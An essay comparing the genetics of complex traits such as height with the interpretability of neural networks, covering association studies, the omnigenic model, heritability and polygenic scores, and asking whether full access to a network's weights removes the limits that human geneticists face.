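# Where the comparison between complex-trait genetics and neural networks fails

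## Complex traits, neural networks and the comparison between them

Complex traits are characteristics, such as height or the risk of type 2 diabetes, that depend on many genetic differences between people and also on the environment. Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that a training procedure sets automatically. In both cases, researchers are trying to explain a property of the whole, such as a person's height or a chatbot's answers, in terms of a very large number of parts, most of which matter little individually. Over the past two decades, geneticists have learned how many genetic differences influence ordinary human traits, and some writers expect neural networks to be hard to explain in the same way. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that someone who studies a network can read every number in it, switch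 off any part, copy the whole, retrain it and run it on any input, whereas geneticists who study human populations can read people's DNA but cannot do the rest.

### Height and the association study

A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for making a molecule, usually a protein. Humans have about 20,000 of them. Most of the DNA sequence is the same in everyone. A place where it differs between people is called a variant, and the most common type is a change in a single chemical letter. Because people inherit one set of chromosomes from each parent, a person generally carries zero, one or two copies of a given version. Most of the variants that matter for complex traits lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes. They seem to work by changing a gene's expression, which is how much of its product a cell makes.

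Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a given population, that is due to genetic differences. For height, *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* puts it at about 80%. This does not mean that genes account for 80% of any one person's height, and the figure would change if diets in the population became more or less equal.

Geneticists run genome-wide association studies (GWAS) to find the variants responsible. *Understanding How Mutations Affect Diseases*, from the Austrian research institute ISTA (2024), describes how researchers compare the DNA of sick and healthy people to look for variants that are more common among the sick. For height, they fit a line through the heights of people with zero, one and two copies of a variant, and the slope is the estimated effect in millimetres per copy. Testing so many variants would produce many false hits by chance, so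 geneticists usually apply a strict threshold, a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸.

Before these studies began, around 2006, most geneticists expected a handful of moderately strong variants per trait. *An expanded view of complex traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) cites a 1999 study of autistic siblings that inferred 15 or more relevant places in the genome (loci), which seemed strikingly high at the time. Studies of height found far more. The first three, with more than 50,000 samples in total, found 54 loci that explained about 5% of the variation. A later one found 697, which explained 16%. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* reports that a study of 5.4 million people then found 12,111 variants, which account for nearly all of the heritability that common variants contribute among Europeans.

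Many effects are too small to pass the threshold except in the largest samples. Boyle and colleagues used the whole distribution of results for height to estimate that 62% of common single-letter variants show some association with it. Many of these variants don't affect height themselves but are inherited along with a nearby variant that does, so the number of causal variants is smaller, though still more than 100,000 by their estimate. The median variant is associated with a height difference of 0.14 mm, a tenth of the median for significant hits. These small effects add up. Suppose that 100,000 variants each change height by 0.15 mm per copy, and that the taller version of each becomes half a percentage point more common. The average person then carries 1,000 more "tall" copies (100,000 variants × 2 copies × 0.005) and is 15 cm taller.

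A polygenic score relies on the same addition. It predicts a person's trait as

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

where xⱼ is the number of copies of variant j and βⱼ is its estimated effect. The formula has no term for epistasis, or interaction, the case where changing two parts together has an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A score can predict well without anyone's knowing how a single one of its variants works.

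In *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 people and found that, on average across 34 traits and diseases, the sequenced variants together capture about 88% of the heritability that family studies imply. Identifying the individual causes is harder and requires enormous samples, and working out what each of them does is harder still.

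### The omnigenic model

R. A. Fisher showed in 1918 that if many genes each contribute a little to a trait, the trait will vary smoothly along a bell curve, as height does. His mathematics holds whatever the genes are, so it doesn't explain why so many of them affect a trait. Boyle, Li and Pritchard later proposed an explanation.

They began with where in the genome the signals lie. For schizophrenia, an earlier analysis had estimated that between 71% and 100% of all million-letter stretches of the genome contribute to heritability. Genes with an evident connection to a disease contributed only modestly more than others. For Crohn's disease, rheumatoid arthritis and schizophrenia, the functional category that contributed most was simply the largest one, the genes for proteins that bind other proteins. But stretches of DNA that are inactive in the relevant tissue contributed little or nothing.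 Almost any gene seemed to contribute, provided that it was active in the relevant cells.

Their explanation, the omnigenic model, divides the genes active in those cells into a modest number of core genes, which affect the trait directly, and peripheral genes, which are the rest. Genes regulate one another, and in a densely connected network any gene is likely to be only a few steps from a core gene. A variant that alters the expression of a peripheral gene therefore slightly affects some core gene. But peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so the combined contribution of their variants can far exceed that of variants in the core genes.

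Diabetes naturally has many causes because it reflects several other traits, such as blood lipids, body fat and the state of the insulin-producing cells. But combining several traits cannot fully explain why complex traits are so polygenic, because *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* shows that even the level of urate, a single molecule, can be hugely polygenic.

Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, turned the proposal into equations. They defined a core gene as one whose product affects the trait by a route that does not pass through the regulation of another gene, and they wrote a person's trait Y as

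Y = Ȳ + γ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + … + γ_M(x_M − x̄_M) + ε

Here Ȳ is the population average, M is the number of core genes, xⱼ is the expression of core gene j, x̄ⱼ is its average, γⱼ is the effect of one unit of expression, and ε stands for environment and chance. Peripheral genes do not appear, since they matter only by changing the x's. Taking variances then splits the genetic part of the variation into three sums:

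genetic variance = Σ γⱼ²·Nearⱼ + Σ γⱼ²·Farⱼ + Σ 2γⱼγₖ·Cⱼₖ

Nearⱼ is the variance in the expression of gene j that comes from variants near the gene. Farⱼ is the variance that comes from variants elsewhere, which act through other genes (trans effects). Cⱼₖ is the genetic covariance between core genes j and k, and the last sum runs over all pairs.

Studies of people, mice, flies and yeast estimate that distant variants account for 60% to 90% of the genetic variance in gene expression, and Liu and colleagues take 70% as typical. If core genes vary independently, the sum over pairs is zero and distant variants supply about 70% of the trait's heritability. If core genes tend to rise and fall together and to push the trait the same way, the sum over pairs dominates, because 200 core genes form 19,900 pairs, and distant variants supply nearly all of the heritability. It is not yet known which case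 holds. In the data that Liu and colleagues examined, positive and negative genetic correlations between genes were about equally common. The pairs will therefore cancel out unless the correlations tend to be positive between genes that push the trait the same way and negative between genes that push it in opposite directions.

LDL cholesterol is a favourable case because researchers already know many of its core genes. The 57 significant loci are rich in genes with well-understood roles in handling lipids, but they explain only about 20% of the heritability, while all the variation that association studies capture explains about 80%. Even for this trait, the boundary between core and peripheral genes is awkward. The strict definition makes *PCSK9* peripheral because it acts by degrading the receptor protein that another gene encodes, yet *PCSK9* is the target of important cholesterol drugs.

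In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018) objected to the division between core and peripheral genes. They accepted that regulation matters and that effects are numerous. But they argued that biological systems have many back-ups (an apparently healthy person carries around 100 variants that disable a gene), and that a common disease might well have a great many core genes, which would make the model hard to distinguish from one with no core genes at all. They also doubted that a large effect marks out an important gene, since many approved drugs act on targets where common variants have only small effects. They considered the word "omnigenic" unnecessary because "polygenic" already covered the case. Boyle and colleagues had already allowed that core and peripheral might be matters of degree, and that some diseases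 might lack core genes altogether. The size of the core matters because a geneticist can give a short account of the last step towards the trait only if the core is small, however many influences lie behind that step.

Ratajczak, Heinig and Falter-Braun (2025), in *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits*, looked for the division between core and peripheral genes in experimental data. Their main case was ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the bowel. They started with 379 genes in which mutations cause single-gene disorders with matching symptoms, and trained a machine-learning system to recognise similar genes. After leaving out doubtful cases, they had 693 confident core genes and 16,117 confident peripheral ones. They then used a catalogue of experiments in which researchers had suppressed or boosted one gene at a time in a cell line that serves as a laboratory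 model of the disease. About a third of these interventions shifted the expression of core genes differently from that of peripheral genes. Random sets of genes showed essentially no such pattern, and genes identified by association studies alone showed hardly any.

The omnigenic model predicts this convergence on a core. The result supports the model, but only to a limited extent, because the core set was itself a prediction and the experiments measured gene expression in cultured cells, not disease in people. When Ratajczak and colleagues simulated changes to two genes at once, they also found frequent interactions among core genes, which the linear equation of Liu and colleagues leaves out. Work on yeast points towards a different arrangement. In *Dynamic genetic architecture of yeast response to environmental perturbation*, the most highly connected loci often have little or no effect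 of their own and instead release or mask the effects of others.

### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its basic unit, the neuron, takes numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a stored number, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

The stored numbers (the w's and b) are the weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly to reduce the network's error on a large collection of examples, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The a's are activations, which the network computes anew for each input. A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of such units and outputs a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights. A number called the seed determines these choices,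 so the same training procedure with a different seed produces a different network.

Interpretability is the study of how networks produce their outputs. Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical role. Features often don't correspond to individual neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. To separate the features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

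A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. Ablation is the most common way to test such a proposal. The researcher removes or neutralises a part, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and observes the effect on the output. In patching, the researcher instead replaces the activation with one from a run on a different input.

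### What corresponds to a gene, and what to a trait

Stated precisely, the comparison is that a network's behaviour depends on a very large number of parts, no small group of which accounts for most of the effect, so any accurate explanation must be very long. That conclusion does not follow from the number of parts alone, because contributions that follow a common pattern can be described briefly however many there are. For example, a one-line law gives the pressure of a gas despite its vast number of molecules.

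Explanation length is how much one must state to account for a behaviour or trait to a given accuracy. It also differs from the statistical ceiling, which is the limit that sample size, correlated variants and the lack of experiments place on what population genetics can learn. In the case of height, larger samples raised the ceiling, increasing the number of loci found from 54 to more than 12,000, and the explanation grew longer as the measurements improved.

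Extending the comparison to neural networks also requires deciding what in a network corresponds to a gene. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021), a self-described rough note by one of the researchers who developed the study of circuits, makes several different choices. It matches weights to DNA when comparing the repeated segments of animal bodies with the reuse of the same weights in several places. When it treats training as a form of natural selection, features correspond to genes or to the species in an ecosystem. It compares the whole network to an organism, a brain and a web of genes that switch one another on and off. It also compares the appearance of the same features in separately trained networks to convergent evolution, such as echolocation in bats and dolphins. Olah offers all of these analogies as speculation and does not try to make them consistent.

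The choice matters a great deal for explanation. A single training example is another candidate, since each example slightly affects the result.

| Counterpart of a gene | What changing one involves | What the comparison then predicts | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weight | Altering one stored number | A vast number of tiny effects, as with variants and height | A single weight seldom has a function that anyone could name |
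| A neuron | Ablating one unit | Single units with several unrelated effects | Features may spread across many neurons |
| A feature | Suppressing one pattern of activation | Perhaps a small core with direct effects and a large periphery | The list of features depends on the method that produced it |
| A training example | Leaving it out and training again | Many examples, each of which shifts behaviour slightly | An example belongs to the network's history and is no part of the finished network |

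If weights are compared to genes, the premise of the comparison is almost trivially true, because nearly every output depends on an enormous number of weights. But it then implies very little about explanation, since there might still be a short account in terms of larger units. Olah gives an example from the early layers of image-recognition networks, where recognising one recurring pattern of connections can simplify a circuit by as much as 50 times. If features are compared to genes, the premise could be false. A handful of features might account for most of a behaviour, and only experiments can show whether they do.

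Olah compares pleiotropy, in which one gene has several unrelated effects, to a polysemantic neuron, which does several unrelated things. This comparison treats neurons as the counterpart of genes, and it shows why the choice of counterpart matters. The omnigenic model implies widespread pleiotropy. Boyle and colleagues expect virtually any variant that affects regulation in a tissue to have weak effects on every disease that works through that tissue, although *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects in complex trait evolution* argues that gene networks are divided into modules, which confine much of the spread. Under the omnigenic model, a gene can have a single molecular function that indirectly affects many traits.

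If the superposition hypothesis is right, several features share a polysemantic neuron because the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Describing the network in terms of features might then give each unit a single meaning. So if neurons are compared to genes, a better choice of units could separate many of the overlapping effects. But if the comparison is between features and genes, a feature with one clear meaning may still influence a great many behaviours downstream, and no change of units will remove that.

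The counterpart of a trait could also be chosen in several ways. It could be one output, such as the probability of a given word after a given prompt, or a behaviour that shows up over many prompts, such as refusing dangerous requests. It could also be a capability such as arithmetic, usually measured by a test score. Broader traits will tend to have more contributors, whatever the network's internal structure. Liu and colleagues make the same point about educational attainment, where each variant's measured effect is an average over its effects on many aspects of behaviour and health, each presumably with its own core genes. An arithmetic test score likewise averages over many kinds of problem, so it could depend on most of a network even if the answer to one sum depends on very little of it.

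How broad a trait is may also affect how it changes with the size of the network. Olah observed that the overall performance of language models improved smoothly as they grew, while basic arithmetic seemed to appear abruptly at around 10 billion weights. He was inclined to interpret this as a switch from one internal strategy to another. Smooth improvement resembles the sum of many small contributions, while an abrupt jump would fit better with a mechanism that needs a few parts to work together.

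### Differences between people and the working of one network

An association study explains why individuals differ. Most interpretability work asks how a single network gets from an input to an output. The gap between these questions is wider than it looks, as the arithmetic of heritability shows. Under the standard assumptions (random mating and effects that simply add), a variant with frequency p and effect β contributes

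2p(1 − p)β²

to the variance of the trait. When everyone carries the same version, p is 0 or 1 and the contribution is zero. A gene without which nobody could grow at all adds nothing to the heritability of height if it is identical in everyone. Natural selection pushes in this direction, because it acts most strongly against the variants with the largest effects and keeps them rare. As Liu and colleagues point out, the genes that matter most to a trait's biology may for this reason contribute less to its heritability than their importance would suggest.

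A diffuse pattern of heritability is therefore weak evidence for an equally diffuse mechanism. Liu and colleagues note that experiments that disable genes one at a time often point much more sharply to genes with relevant functions than association studies do, which partly supports this conclusion. Getting from associations to mechanism is a familiar problem in genetics. Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025) write in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits* that the vast majority of associations remain difficult to interpret, and they use experiments on cells to make progress.

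A description of a population can also be much simpler than a description of its members. Wray and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary disease that depends on 100 loci, each with a risk version at a frequency of 10%. The short rule that risk grows with the number of risk versions covers everyone. The average person carries 20. Patients usually carry more, but each has a nearly unique set, and the same diagnosis may have a different genetic make-up in each.

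Heritability describes variation within a population, so a single trained network has none. Ablating part of a network resembles disabling a gene in one organism, and it can reveal the importance of a part that would never vary between individuals. The nearest equivalent of an association study would be to train many networks with different seeds or data and relate differences in their parts to differences in their behaviour. The finding that most of the genome contributes to differences in height therefore bears most directly on why two networks trained with the same recipe behave differently. Applying it to how either network works requires a further argument.

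## What limited human genetics: sample size, correlated variants and no experiments

The statistical limits on human genetics have several separate causes. Larger samples steadily reduce sampling noise, but other obstacles come from how people inherit DNA, choose partners and raise children, and from geneticists' inability to experiment on people.

### The sample needed to find one small effect

Suppose that a geneticist measures a trait in N people and estimates the effect β of a variant with frequency p, where β is in units of the trait's standard deviation. Everything else that influences the trait acts as noise, and it gives the estimate a standard error of about 1/√(2p(1 − p)N). To pass the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the estimate must lie about 5.45 standard errors from zero. Setting β equal to 5.45 standard errors and squaring gives

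N ≈ 30/q, with q = 2p(1 − p)β²

where q is the share of the trait's variance that the variant explains. Since the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it, the odds of detection with this many people are about even. Under the formula for statistical power in Gymrek Lab's *Power to detect associations*, an 80% chance of detection takes about 40/q.

Among adults of one sex, height has a standard deviation of about 7 cm. A variant with a frequency of 50% that adds 1.4 mm per copy therefore explains 0.0002 of the variance, and finding it takes about 150,000 people. A variant at the same frequency that adds 0.3 mm explains 0.00001 of the variance and takes about 3 million people to find, and one that adds 0.14 mm takes 15 million. Rarer variants require larger studies. At a frequency of 1%, a variant takes about 25 times as many people to find as one with the same effect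 per copy at a frequency of 50%.

Because of the threshold, the number of detected variants can rise suddenly as samples grow. If 10,000 variants each explained 0.001% of the variance, or 10% in total, a study of a million people would detect only about 110 of them, a study of 3 million about half, and a study of 5 million about 95%. The first 110 would pass the threshold only because chance inflated their estimated effects by at least 70%, a bias geneticists call the winner's curse.

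Real effects vary in size, so discoveries accumulate more evenly. Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, reanalysed earlier studies and subsets of their own data with one method:

| People in the study | Independent variants found | Share of the genome in associated segments |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
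| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 2.5 million | 7,020 | 13.6% |
| 4.1 million | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5.3 million | 12,111 | 21.6% |

The data in all but the last row come from people of European ancestry. Height is an easy trait to study because it is highly heritable and simple to measure. Yengo and colleagues estimate by rough extrapolation that a comparable map would require 10 million people for inflammatory bowel disease, 35 million for schizophrenia and 50 million for body mass index.

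### Predicting a trait without finding its causes

A polygenic score does not have to wait for each variant to pass the threshold, because it can use noisy estimates for all of them. Daetwyler, Villanueva and Woolliams (2008), in *Accuracy of Predicting the Genetic Risk of Disease Using a Genome-Wide Approach*, worked out how accurate such a score can be. Take M independent loci whose effects simply add, and scale the trait so that its variance is 1. The true effects then contribute h², the heritability, to the variance of the score. Each estimate also carries an error that contributes about 1/N, so the errors contribute M/N in total. The squared correlation between the score and a person's true genetic value is therefore h²/(h² + M/N). Since the genetic value itself accounts for only h² of the trait, the share of the trait's variance that the score predicts is

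R² = h² × h²/(h² + M/N) = h²/(1 + M/(Nh²))

With h² = 0.5 and M = 60,000, R² is about 0.23 for a study of 100,000 people and 0.45 for one of a million. R² cannot exceed 0.5, however large the study.

M includes loci with no effect, because the researcher doesn't know which ones to leave out, and estimating each one's effect adds error. When Daetwyler and colleagues simulated a trait with a heritability of 0.5 in which 95% of the loci had no effect, the accuracy was almost exactly what the formula predicted.

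The two formulas together show that a study can predict a trait well before it has found most of the loci involved. Suppose that 50,000 of the 60,000 loci each explain 0.00001 of the variance. A study of 100,000 people would probably not detect any of them, yet its score would predict 23% of the variation. With a million people, the score would be close to its maximum, but the study would have found only about 550 loci, roughly 1% of the total.

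The value of M is uncertain. Because neighbouring variants are correlated, M is the number of independent pieces of DNA that would produce the same amount of noise. *Efficient polygenic risk scores for biobank scale data* derives it from how much the genetic similarity between pairs of people varies. *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* assumes 60,000 when it uses the formula to choose which traits to make scores for. But *Meta-GWAS Accuracy and Power (MetaGAP) Calculator*, which uses a more elaborate model, matched real results best with 250,000 independent pieces, of which 20,000 affected the trait. Raising M from 60,000 to 250,000 in Daetwyler's formula lowers the predicted accuracy for 100,000 people from 0.23 to 0.08. For 4 million people, about the number of Europeans in the height study, the formula predicts 0.49 with the smaller M and 0.44 with the larger. The best score of Yengo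 and colleagues reached 0.447 in Europeans, which fits the larger M better, although differences between the 281 studies they combined could also have lowered the accuracy.

### Correlated neighbours

Parents pass on chromosomes in long pieces, so a person who inherits one variant usually inherits its neighbours too. This correlation, called linkage disequilibrium, lets a study detect a causal variant it didn't measure through a neighbour it did, but it also makes it hard to tell which of them is the cause. If two variants have a squared correlation of r², separating their effects takes about 1/(1 − r²) times as many people as measuring the effect of one alone. At r² = 0.99 that is 100 times as many, so a study that would have needed 3 million people needs 300 million. If the two variants always occur together, their effects can't be separated with any number of people.

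For this reason, the results for height form a map of regions. Yengo and colleagues drew a window of 35,000 letters on each side of every significant variant, because earlier work had predicted that the causal variant would lie within that distance more than 80% of the time. The windows merged into 7,209 segments with an average length of about 90,000 letters. The densest cluster, 25 separate signals within 100,000 letters, is near *ACAN*, a gene in which mutations cause short stature. Yengo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is several distinct causal variants. But the 25 signals are also partly a proxy for the length of a repeated stretch of DNA, and they account for more than 40% of the variation in that length between people. A region also doesn't always identify a gene, since up to 31% of the significant variants are more than 50,000 letters from the nearest one.

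### Ancestry, families and partners

Some genetic variants correlate with a trait without affecting it. If a variant is more common in one part of a country, and people there stay at school longer for historical reasons, the variant will be associated with schooling even if it has no effect on it. Geneticists try to remove this bias by adjusting for ancestry and place of birth. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, a post on the genetics blog The Infinitesimal, describes how such adjustments by Wainschtein and colleagues changed the heritability estimates for educational attainment and a score on an intelligence test. The estimates fell from 48–61% to 40–43% after adjustment for ancestry, and to 32–34% after successively finer adjustments for geography. Nobody knows whether the last adjustment went too far or not far enough. The same adjustments left the estimate for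 height essentially unchanged.

Families cause a similar problem, because parents provide both a child's genes and much of its environment. Comparing full siblings is a good solution because each child gets a random half of each parent's DNA, which makes the genetic differences between siblings independent of their parents' ancestry, income and habits. The height score based on significant variants explains about 33% of the variance between siblings, which differences between families could not produce. But sibling comparisons use only part of the available variation, so they need very large samples. The Infinitesimal cites a study of educational attainment in about 80,000 pairs of siblings that put heritability at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points, which means sampling noise could account for the whole estimate.

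People's choice of partners adds correlations between variants across the whole genome. Tall people tend to have children with tall people, so a child who inherits a height-increasing variant on one chromosome is slightly more likely to inherit others elsewhere. The estimated effect of the first variant then includes part of the effects of the others. Wainschtein and colleagues estimated the heritability of height from the same genomes with two statistical methods, which gave 0.71 and 0.86. Correcting the second method for the similarity of partners lowered its estimate to 0.70.

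### Why geneticists cannot simply run the experiment

An experimenter could separate the effects of correlated neighbouring variants by changing one DNA letter at a time, and could avoid confounding by assigning environments at random. Researchers can edit human cells in a dish and cross yeast strains, but they can't study a trait like height in a dish of cells. In people, geneticists have to rely on natural variation and inheritance within families. The random inheritance that makes sibling studies valuable shuffles large pieces of chromosome, so it leaves neighbouring variants together, and it never produces the same combination twice except in identical twins.

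Twins are the nearest thing to cloned people, but researchers can't control their upbringing. Cesarini and Visscher (2017), in *Genetics and educational attainment*, compared the heights of Swedish brothers born between 1951 and 1970. The correlation was 0.928 for identical twins and 0.521 for fraternal twins. Identical twins share all of their DNA and fraternal twins share about half of what varies, so doubling the difference between the correlations gives a heritability of 81%. This assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'. Full brothers who grew up in separate households had a correlation of 0.468, and doubling that gives 94%, assuming instead that their environments had nothing in common. For cognitive skills, the same two calculations give 58% and 72%. Researchers can't test either assumption by assigning babies to homes at random.

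Even a perfect estimate of heritability would not predict the effect of an intervention, which usually has to be found by trying it. Cesarini and Visscher point out that eyesight could be almost 100% heritable in a population where few children have glasses, yet handing out glasses would still work very well.

### How much heritability is still missing

Early association studies found variants that explained little of the heritability estimated from family studies, and geneticists called the rest missing heritability. *Using Extended Genealogy to Estimate Components of Heritability* (2013) lists explanations proposed at the time, including undetected common variants with small effects, rare variants, large structural changes in the DNA, interactions, and family-study estimates that were too high.

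Wainschtein and colleagues divide the gap in two. "Hiding" heritability is the difference between what the significant variants explain and what all common variants explain together. It should disappear as samples grow, and for height in Europeans it nearly has. The 12,111 significant variants predict about 40% of the variation, which is about 80% of what common variants can explain. The 7,209 segments around them cover only about a fifth of the genome but contain essentially all of the heritability from common variants. When Yengo and colleagues drew segments around randomly chosen variants with similar properties, those segments accounted for only about 27% of it.

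"Still-missing" heritability is the gap between the heritability that common variants explain and the heritability estimated from relatives. Larger association studies of the same common variants cannot close it. Wainschtein and colleagues studied this gap by adding rare variants, with frequencies as low as 0.01%, for a total of 40 million variants. Averaged over 34 traits, common variants captured 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rare variants captured another 20%. For 15 traits with reasonably precise estimates, no significant gap remained. Height still has a gap, with heritability estimated at 0.71 from the sequences and 0.88 from relatives. For the length of telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, the sequences captured only about a third of the heritability estimated from relatives.

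Researchers have not yet traced most of this heritability to specific places in the genome. They can estimate the combined contribution of millions of variants, without identifying any of them, by comparing how similar people are in their DNA with how similar they are in a trait. On average, the individual associations that Wainschtein and colleagues found accounted for 31% of the heritability from common variants and 11% of that from rare ones.

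The remaining 12% could come from still rarer variants, from structural changes that the sequencing method reads poorly, or from the roughly 8% of the genome that is absent from the reference sequence. It could also be an illusion if the benchmark for heritability is too high. The Infinitesimal argues that such an error explains most of the heritability that originally seemed to be missing. Twin studies put the average heritability of common traits at 50% to 60%, while a method based on random inheritance from parents, one based on siblings and the sequencing study all give about 30%, in three different sets of data. The agreement is impressive, but the averages cover different collections of traits, and individual traits can differ. For body mass index, sibling studies give 39% to 55% and the other two methods 29% to 34%, which may reflect interactions.

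### Neural networks against simple sums

Polygenic scores add up the effects of variants as if each worked alone. Genes do interact, so a more flexible predictor might do better. Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, tested this with 28 traits and 125,000 people of European ancestry from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. For each trait they trained two neural networks of the same size, one ordinary and one without the nonlinear function that each unit normally applies to its total. Without that function, the layers reduce to a single weighted sum, so any advantage of the ordinary network would suggest interactions.

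The ordinary networks predicted better than the purely linear ones, by a median of about 7%, but they reached only 93% of the accuracy of an existing linear polygenic score. With up to 198 facts about people's lives and health as additional inputs, they still reached only 95% of the accuracy of a linear regression with the same information.

The comparison was uneven in some respects. The existing scores came from separate studies with at least 50,000 people each, while the networks learned from 75,000. But Kelemen and colleagues multiplied the networks' inputs by the weights from those same scores, so a network could have matched the existing score just by adding up its inputs. Also, 21 of the 28 traits were cancers, in which mutations acquired during life play a large part. Sigurdsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics*, did find that a nonlinear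 network outperformed a linear model for type 1 diabetes, in a larger sample of about 414,000 people.

Even the 7% advantage may not all come from real interactions, because correlated variants can produce a false one. If a study hasn't measured a causal variant, but two measured variants near it predict it better together than either does alone, the two will seem to interact even though neither affects the trait. According to Kelemen and colleagues, many reported interactions affecting gene expression turned out to be errors of this kind. In their simulations, ordinary networks beat linear ones by 3.7% on a trait with no interactions. They fed in the weights of the existing scores to reduce this problem, and in a simulation with missing causal variants this removed most of the false advantage.

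In the most surprising simulation, a trait depended entirely on interactions among groups of four variants, yet ordinary networks beat linear ones by only about 10%. A smaller example shows how adding up separate effects can do so well. Suppose that a trait goes up by one unit only in people who carry both version A and version B of two independent genes, and that half the population carries each. Carrying A still raises the trait by half a unit on average, because half of A's carriers also have B, and the same is true of carrying B. Adding these two average effects captures two-thirds of the variance. That share rises to about 95% if 90% of people carry each version, because people who lack both are too rare to reveal much of the interaction, and falls to 18% if only 10% carry each.

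Kelemen and colleagues distinguish functional epistasis, in which parts of a mechanism depend on one another, from statistical epistasis, in which adding up the variants' separate effects fails to predict the variation in a population. A mechanism can have a lot of functional epistasis and produce little statistical epistasis, so the success of additive scores is good evidence about how people vary but weak evidence about how their genes work together. These scores use each variant's average effect over the combinations that occur in the population, and those averages may predict poorly for a combination that almost nobody has.

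### Measuring every effect and stating a short mechanism

A multiplication table for the whole numbers from 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries. A clerk could copy both the table and a telephone directory with the same number of entries without error. One line of instructions could replace the table, but a replacement for the directory would have to be nearly as long as the directory itself. An accurate copy makes it easier to look for a rule, but doesn't guarantee that one exists.

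The common variants that affect height in Europeans have been nearly fully mapped, but Yengo and colleagues can describe the mechanism only briefly and coarsely. The significant variants cluster near genes in which mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. The same broad groups of genes already stood out in a study of 130,000 people, and they have continued to do so as the sample grew about 40-fold and the list of variants 50-fold. This description is far too coarse to explain why one variant adds 0.3 mm and its neighbour adds nothing. Yengo and colleagues call identifying the genes responsible, and how variants act through them, a key bottleneck.

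There are two possible reasons why nobody can derive the 12,111 effects from a shorter description. Geneticists may lack the experiments that would reveal the pattern, in which case the obstacle is the statistical ceiling and better access would remove it. Or the effects may depend on so many separate molecular details that no short description could reproduce them, in which case geneticists would still end up with a very long list even if they could run every experiment.

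## The case that full access removes the limit

Many researchers who study the insides of neural networks expect them to be easier to explain than organisms. They argue that biologists have struggled with poor measurements and a shortage of experiments, and that network researchers have neither problem. They usually compare networks to brains, but the same argument applies to genomes. If geneticists can't shorten the list of 12,111 height variants because they can't experiment on people, then researchers who can run almost any experiment should do much better.

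### Advantages over neuroscience

Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) compares studying artificial networks with studying brains. A neuroscientist can record from only some of a brain's neurons, has little choice about which ones, and can present only a limited number of stimuli. Someone studying an artificial network can record how every neuron responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and the neurons don't tire or change, so the researcher can record from the same ones again.

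A neural network's weights show directly how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. Neuroscientists have put great effort into mapping which neurons in the brain connect to which, but even a complete map would not give them this information.

Neuroscientists can switch some neurons on and off with optogenetics, but doing so in a neural network is trivial. Olah cites one experiment that removed trees and windows from computer-generated images by switching off neurons, and another that made a game-playing network unable to detect one type of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Researchers at different institutions can also study the same network, whereas a neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron can't share it with colleagues elsewhere and will soon lose access to it. Olah and his collaborators, for example, all know one neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition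 network, as a car detector.

Correlation is one of the hardest problems in Olah's work. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the head, an ear, or something in the background that often appears with dogs. Geneticists have the same trouble with neighbouring variants, and they depend on the few people who inherit one without the other. A researcher with a network can create new images instead. In a method called feature visualisation, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make the neuron respond more strongly. If an ear appears on its own, the neuron probably detects ears. The method is imperfect because the image also depends on constraints that researchers add to make it recognisable.

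One advantage on the list, weight sharing, comes from how people design networks and has little to do with access. Designers of image-recognition networks make many neurons share the same weights so that the network detects the same pattern in every part of an image. This can reduce the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct ones, few enough for a person to study one by one. Unlike noise-free recordings and easy ablation, which improve the measurements, shared weights shorten the explanation itself.

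### Five obstacles in human genetics

The same kinds of access would remove most of the obstacles that geneticists face when they study people.

| What a researcher can do to a network | Obstacle in human genetics | Why the obstacle disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Read every weight and activation | Some variants go unmeasured | A computer needs every weight to run the network, so none can be missing |
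| Ablate one part | Confounding: neighbouring variants, ancestry and upbringing vary together | The researcher chooses what to change, and nothing else changes with it |
| Copy the whole network | People differ in so many ways that the effect of one variant is hard to see | Two copies are identical except for the chosen change |
| Retrain from the beginning | Human evolution happened only once | The researcher can repeat training with another seed or other data and compare the results |
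| Choose any input | Geneticists can't control people's environments | The researcher can keep the input fixed or change a single word of it |

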